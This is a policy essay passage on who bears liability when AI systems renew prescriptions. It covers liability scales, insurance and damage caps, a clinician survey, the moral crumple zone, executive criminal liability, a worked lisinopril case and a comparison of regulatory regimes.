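Bressman's group proposed a sliding scale that shifts liability from the clinician and institution to the developer as an AI system takes on lower-risk work with more autonomy. This closely follows the control principle, because a physician can stop a bad chemotherapy dose that requires their approval but not a routine renewal they never see. The scale also gives developers a reason to be careful about asking for more autonomy for their systems, because they would take on more liability.

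The scale is harder to apply when the risk depends on the patient. Renewing a blood pressure drug is low-risk for most people but dangerous for someone with failing kidneys. If the licence classes the whole task as low-risk, the developer pays for injuries to both groups. If it classes each patient separately, the parties may not know who is liable until after an injury, which would defeat much of the scale's purpose. Insurers would find a single classification for the whole task far easier to price.

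A developer might also keep a clinician in the process in name only, so that the clinician stayed liable. To prevent this, the scale would have to depend on what the clinician actually reviewed rather than on the level of autonomy stated on the licence.

### Insurance and the Cicero act

The Cicero Institute's act puts most of the financial burden on the licensed company. Malpractice cover must reflect "the scale of patient encounters", but the amount the act gives as an example is only $3 million in total.

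That may be adequate for one physician. But suppose a faulty update seriously injures 200 patients before anyone stops it, and a court would award each $300,000. The claims would total $60 million, and a $3 million policy would pay each patient $15,000. Under the wording about scale, the director could demand a much larger policy, and a service with hundreds of thousands of patients should have one.

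Insurers may not want to sell liability coverage for autonomous AI. If one physician in a thousand makes a bad mistake, the insurer can cover the loss with premiums from the other 999. But a thousand clinics using the same software version can all make the same mistake in the same week. An insurer would probably limit what it pays for any single update, and that limit would apply when patients most need the money.

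An insurer can also act as a kind of regulator. If 1 renewal in 100,000 led to a $300,000 claim, the expected cost would be $3 per renewal, most of Doctronic's $4 fee. At 1 in a million, it would be 30 cents. A company that could show it had the lower rate would pay much lower premiums, and one that lost its cover would have to stop. But a company would need about 300,000 renewals without a claim to rule out the higher rate with 95% confidence, so the insurer would have to guess at first. It might ask for audits and a check of recent test results in place of a long claims record.

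During the provisional period, the act caps non-economic damages, which compensate patients for pain, disability and similar losses, at an amount set by each state. The cap protects only companies that substantially comply with the act and its consent rules, and it does not apply to gross negligence, reckless disregard or wilful misconduct. Economic damages, such as medical bills and lost wages, are not capped. A fully autonomous service must warn patients about the possible limit before treating them.

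Cicero intends the cap to encourage companies to enter the market. The cap would mainly reduce compensation for retired people, children and others with no wages to lose, because most of their damages are non-economic. They would also have less protection in the years when the state knew least about the service.

The act places surprisingly little liability on the medical director, the physician responsible for overseeing safety protocols, quality assurance and the rules for passing cases to humans. Holding the post does not count as practising medicine on individual patients, and does not by itself make the director liable for what the AI does. That is fair for a single unforeseeable error among thousands of renewals, but it would be less fair if the director had approved a protocol that ignored overdue blood tests. The words "by itself" seem to leave room for a claim in that case, but the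 act doesn't describe one.

### What prescribers would accept

LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 US clinicians who can prescribe, the people who might end up supervising these systems. Three-quarters were physicians, and most of the rest were nurse practitioners. Among all respondents, 86% already used AI at work.

Few respondents wanted AI to prescribe without a clinician's approval. Autonomous refills of low-risk drugs had 23.5% support for patients without complex conditions and 14% for patients with them. Support was 5% or lower for refills of high-risk drugs and for all new prescriptions, and more than 83% opposed them. Utah's choice to begin with renewals matches the only use that had noticeable support, though most respondents did not favour that use either.

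The survey then described an AI that stops and sends the case to a clinician whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. The confidence scores would be calibrated, meaning the AI is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. About two-thirds of respondents (67.4%) would not permit AI prescribing without this mechanism.

Whether the threshold was calibrated mattered more to respondents than whether there was one. On a five-point scale, where 3 meant about as safe as an AI with no threshold, they rated a calibrated threshold 3.71 and an uncalibrated one 2.06. They thought an unreliable warning was worse than none, perhaps because people would assume that no warning meant no danger. They disagreed about who should set the threshold, but only 5.3% chose the AI company.

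Preferences also depended on why the AI's confidence was low. In one scenario, several drugs were reasonable and the evidence favoured none of them (aleatoric uncertainty). Here, 71% wanted to see the competing options and 15.3% wanted only the patient's data, with no recommendation. In the other, the AI's training data included few similar patients (epistemic uncertainty), and 36.9% wanted the options while 46.9% wanted only the data. LaRocco and colleagues suggest that liability could be divided the same way, with the clinician answering for a choice between reasonable options and the developer for a system that acted beyond what its training covered.

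#### Four versions of the same injury

To measure blame, the survey used four short scenarios in which an AI issued a new prescription and the patient had a serious adverse reaction. In two, the AI did not report its confidence or request a review. In the other two, it reported its confidence and referred the case to a clinician, who agreed with the AI and recorded why. Each pair had a low-confidence and a high-confidence version. Respondents rated the responsibility of five parties from 0 to 5: the AI company, the regulator that cleared the system, the health system, the clinician and the patient.

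In all four cases, respondents on average assigned more responsibility to the three organisations than to the two individuals. The gap was smallest when the AI had reported low confidence and the clinician had gone ahead anyway. When the AI had not requested a review, respondents blamed the AI company slightly more (0.29 points) if the system had been highly confident. When a clinician had reviewed the case, they blamed the clinician slightly less (0.16 points) if the AI had been highly confident. Respondents blamed patients least in every case, even though the patients had consented to the use of AI.

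The headline comparison is weaker than it sounds because it averages the clinician with the patient. If respondents gave the clinician 4 points and the patient 1, the individual average would be 2.5. Three organisations with 3 points each would then seem more responsible than "individuals", even though the clinician scored highest. The result supports holding organisations responsible, but it doesn't show that respondents would assign little responsibility to a reviewing clinician.

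The sample is also limited because the researchers recruited through email lists and most respondents came from one university-associated hospital system. People who feel strongly about AI were probably more likely to answer, and the researchers expect some negative bias. The 23.5% who supported low-risk refills were 32 people. Even if the sample had been random, the true figure could easily be seven points higher or lower. The blame cases involved new prescriptions, so they may not predict reactions to a bad renewal.

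Respondents also had an interest in the outcome, since their own profession was one of the five parties. One wrote, "If providers are taking liability, they should be compensated." A survey of patients or software engineers might divide the blame differently. The findings are most useful for understanding what clinicians would require before agreeing to supervise these systems, including a real chance to review the case.

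### The moral crumple zone

Without that chance, a clinician may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it, even if that person had little control over what happened.

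After the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, which was testing the car. The car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Investigators found that its software had failed to classify her correctly, and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

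Vasquez was partly to blame, because she had been looking at her phone instead of the road. Such cases are difficult because the human has usually done something wrong, and that is easier to prove than a series of design decisions by many people. But Uber had designed her job, and people are bad at watching a machine that almost never needs help.

Patients can still sue Utah's named prescribers, even though the state has promised not to discipline them. A clinician could argue that they owed no duty to a patient they had never dealt with, and might win. But a settlement paid on the clinician's behalf would go on their permanent record, unlike a payment by the company alone.

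If clinicians were completely shielded from liability, a physician paid to review renewals would have less reason to read them, because missing a dangerous one would carry no liability. The fairest rule is probably the one the survey respondents chose, that clinicians should answer for cases they had the time and information to judge. A company that claims a clinician's protection should have to prove that the review took place.

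### When executives answer personally

Company officers decide how many reviewers to hire and how quickly to release an update, but they rarely face malpractice claims, though they sometimes face criminal liability.

The strictest rule comes from *United States v. Park* (1975). In the early 1970s the FDA found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse owned by Acme Markets, a national supermarket chain, and wrote to its president, John Park. Inspectors returned and found rodents again. Park said he had relied on his staff to deal with the problem, but the Supreme Court upheld his conviction under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, for which he had been fined $250. Prosecutors had to prove only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so, not that he took part in it or intended it. An officer can avoid liability by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

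Later penalties under the same doctrine were heavier. Three Purdue Pharma executives pleaded guilty in 2007 to misbranding OxyContin, paid $34.5 million between them and lost the right to work with federal health programmes for years. Two egg producers received three-month jail sentences after their eggs caused a salmonella outbreak, and an appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016.

The Park doctrine could apply to AI prescribing because a drug dispensed without a valid prescription is misbranded, and the statute also covers people who cause the violation. If a court decided that an AI's renewals were not valid prescriptions, the company's president could face charges without having known about any particular patient. But the doctrine requires a violation of the drug law, so it would not cover a careless renewal that was legally valid, which would be malpractice rather than misbranding.

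Prosecutors took a different approach with Done Global, a telehealth company whose clinicians prescribed stimulants such as Adderall. They charged its founder, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, the psychiatrist David Brody, over more than 40 million pills and more than $100 million in revenue. They alleged that the company kept first appointments under 30 minutes, did not pay clinicians for follow-up care, and let patients automate monthly refill requests. In November 2025 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted both executives of illegally distributing stimulants and conspiring to commit health care fraud.

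The founder was not a clinician, so no medical board could have suspended her. The jury held her responsible for a system that shaped what other people prescribed. An executive who wrote similar rules into an AI's instructions would have even more control, because there would be no clinician to risk their job by refusing on professional grounds. The stored instructions might also give prosecutors clearer evidence than a pay policy does.

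The Done case is a limited precedent because its prescribers were human and the drugs were controlled substances, which Utah's pilots exclude. The main charges also required proof that the executives knew what they were doing. An executive who releases an untested update for a blood pressure service without much thought would probably fall outside both *Park* and the Done charges. States could cover such cases by requiring a named officer to certify that the company had tested each version, with personal penalties for a false certificate. The officer would then be responsible for something entirely within their control.

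### One overdue potassium test

A hypothetical 71-year-old man takes lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. Lisinopril can raise potassium in the blood, and too much potassium can stop the heart. His physician wanted a blood test every year, but his last one was 19 months ago, and his kidneys have weakened since.

He asks an AI service to renew his prescription. A telehealth company built the service on another company's model and does not require health records. The service asks if his blood tests are up to date, and he replies that he thinks so. It approves another 90 days. Five weeks later his heart stops. He survives with permanent memory problems, $180,000 in medical bills and non-economic harm that a jury would value at $600,000.

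A confidence threshold might not have saved him. The request looked like thousands of others, so the model could have assigned it a high confidence score that was justified on average. A rule that sent anyone without a dated test result to a physician would have caught the problem.

Under a contract like Doctronic's, once physicians review only a sample, the telehealth company, which has a log of the question and the answer, explains the renewal to the state Office. The clinician named on the prescription may never have heard of the patient. The patient can sue the company, but the contract doesn't guarantee that it has insurance. The Office can stop the service by ending the agreement. Utah's draft law would let the patient recover all $780,000 from any one party that controlled the system. The telehealth company would clearly qualify, but the model's supplier would probably argue that it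 did not.

Now suppose the law requires a physician to approve each renewal, and one approved this request after 20 seconds. The medical board can ask why the physician accepted "I think so" as a test result, and it can order training or a suspension. The physician's malpractice insurer pays. None of this changes the software, which may show the same reassuring answer to another physician the next day.

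The AMA's shield could change that result. Bettelheim reports that the AMA's example of a hard case is a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, which the physician may be unable to verify. If the screen showed a false test date, the physician would have a good claim to protection and the vendor should pay. If the screen showed only the patient's vague answer, the physician could have asked for the result and should share the blame.

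Under the proposal from Bressman's group, the renewal would probably count as low-risk work with high autonomy, so the developer would be liable. The digital licensing board could demand a patch and suspend the system until the patch worked. But the base model did nothing unusual. The telehealth company made the mistake when it chose to accept the patient's word, and the proposal would have to treat that company as a developer to hold it liable.

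The Cicero act avoids that question by licensing the telehealth company. The company's responsible official must answer the director's questions and can use the stored instructions to do so, but perhaps not the underlying model. The medical director oversaw the protocol but is not automatically liable. During the provisional period, a state cap of $250,000 would limit the patient's award to $430,000 instead of $780,000. He might get the full amount by proving gross negligence, for example by showing that the company had ignored earlier injuries from overdue tests. The director can restrict lisinopril renewals or suspend the company, but the medical board has no power over the service.

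If the FDA regulated the service as a device, the manufacturer would have to report the injury and could recall the faulty version in every state at once. To get compensation, the patient would have to show a defect, and he could point to an obvious alternative design that required a test date. But if the service had gone through full premarket approval, which demands the most testing, federal law might block much of his claim.

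The case suggests separating the patient's claim from the dispute over fault. The patient should be able to recover in full from the deployer, because he can identify it from its website and it chose the check that failed. The deployer could then claim a share from the model's supplier if the model had ignored a correct instruction, or from a physician who had actually reviewed the case. This satisfies both principles, because the patient is paid first and the final cost falls on whoever had control. It works only if the deployer's insurance grows with its number of patients. Otherwise the first large failure would bankrupt the deployer and leave patients to sort out the shares themselves.

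| Function | Contract like Doctronic's | Licensed human approves each case | System licence (Bressman's group) | Company licence (Cicero act) | Device regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard setting | State Office, in the contract | Medical board and examiners | Digital licensing board | Division director, with a two-thirds board vote for new general restrictions | FDA |
| Deterrence falls on | Company, through loss of permission and lawsuits | Physician, through discipline and lawsuits | Developer, or clinician and institution for riskier work | Company, through fines, discipline and lawsuits | Manufacturer, and sometimes its officers |
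| Incapacitation | Office ends the agreement | Board suspends the physician, but the software continues | Board suspends the system | Director suspends the company | Manufacturer recalls the version, under FDA oversight |
| Loyalty to the patient | Company, through limits on using patient data | Physician, as a professional duty | Supervising clinician, if there is one | Company, as a statutory duty | No specific bearer |
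| Answerability | Company, to the Office | Physician, to the board and the courts | Developer, to the board | Responsible official, to the director | Manufacturer, to the FDA |
| Compensation | Company, with no insurance clause | Physician's insurer | Developer for low-risk autonomous work, clinician and institution for the rest | Company's insurer, with a temporary cap on some damages | Manufacturer, if the patient proves a defect and federal law doesn't block the claim |
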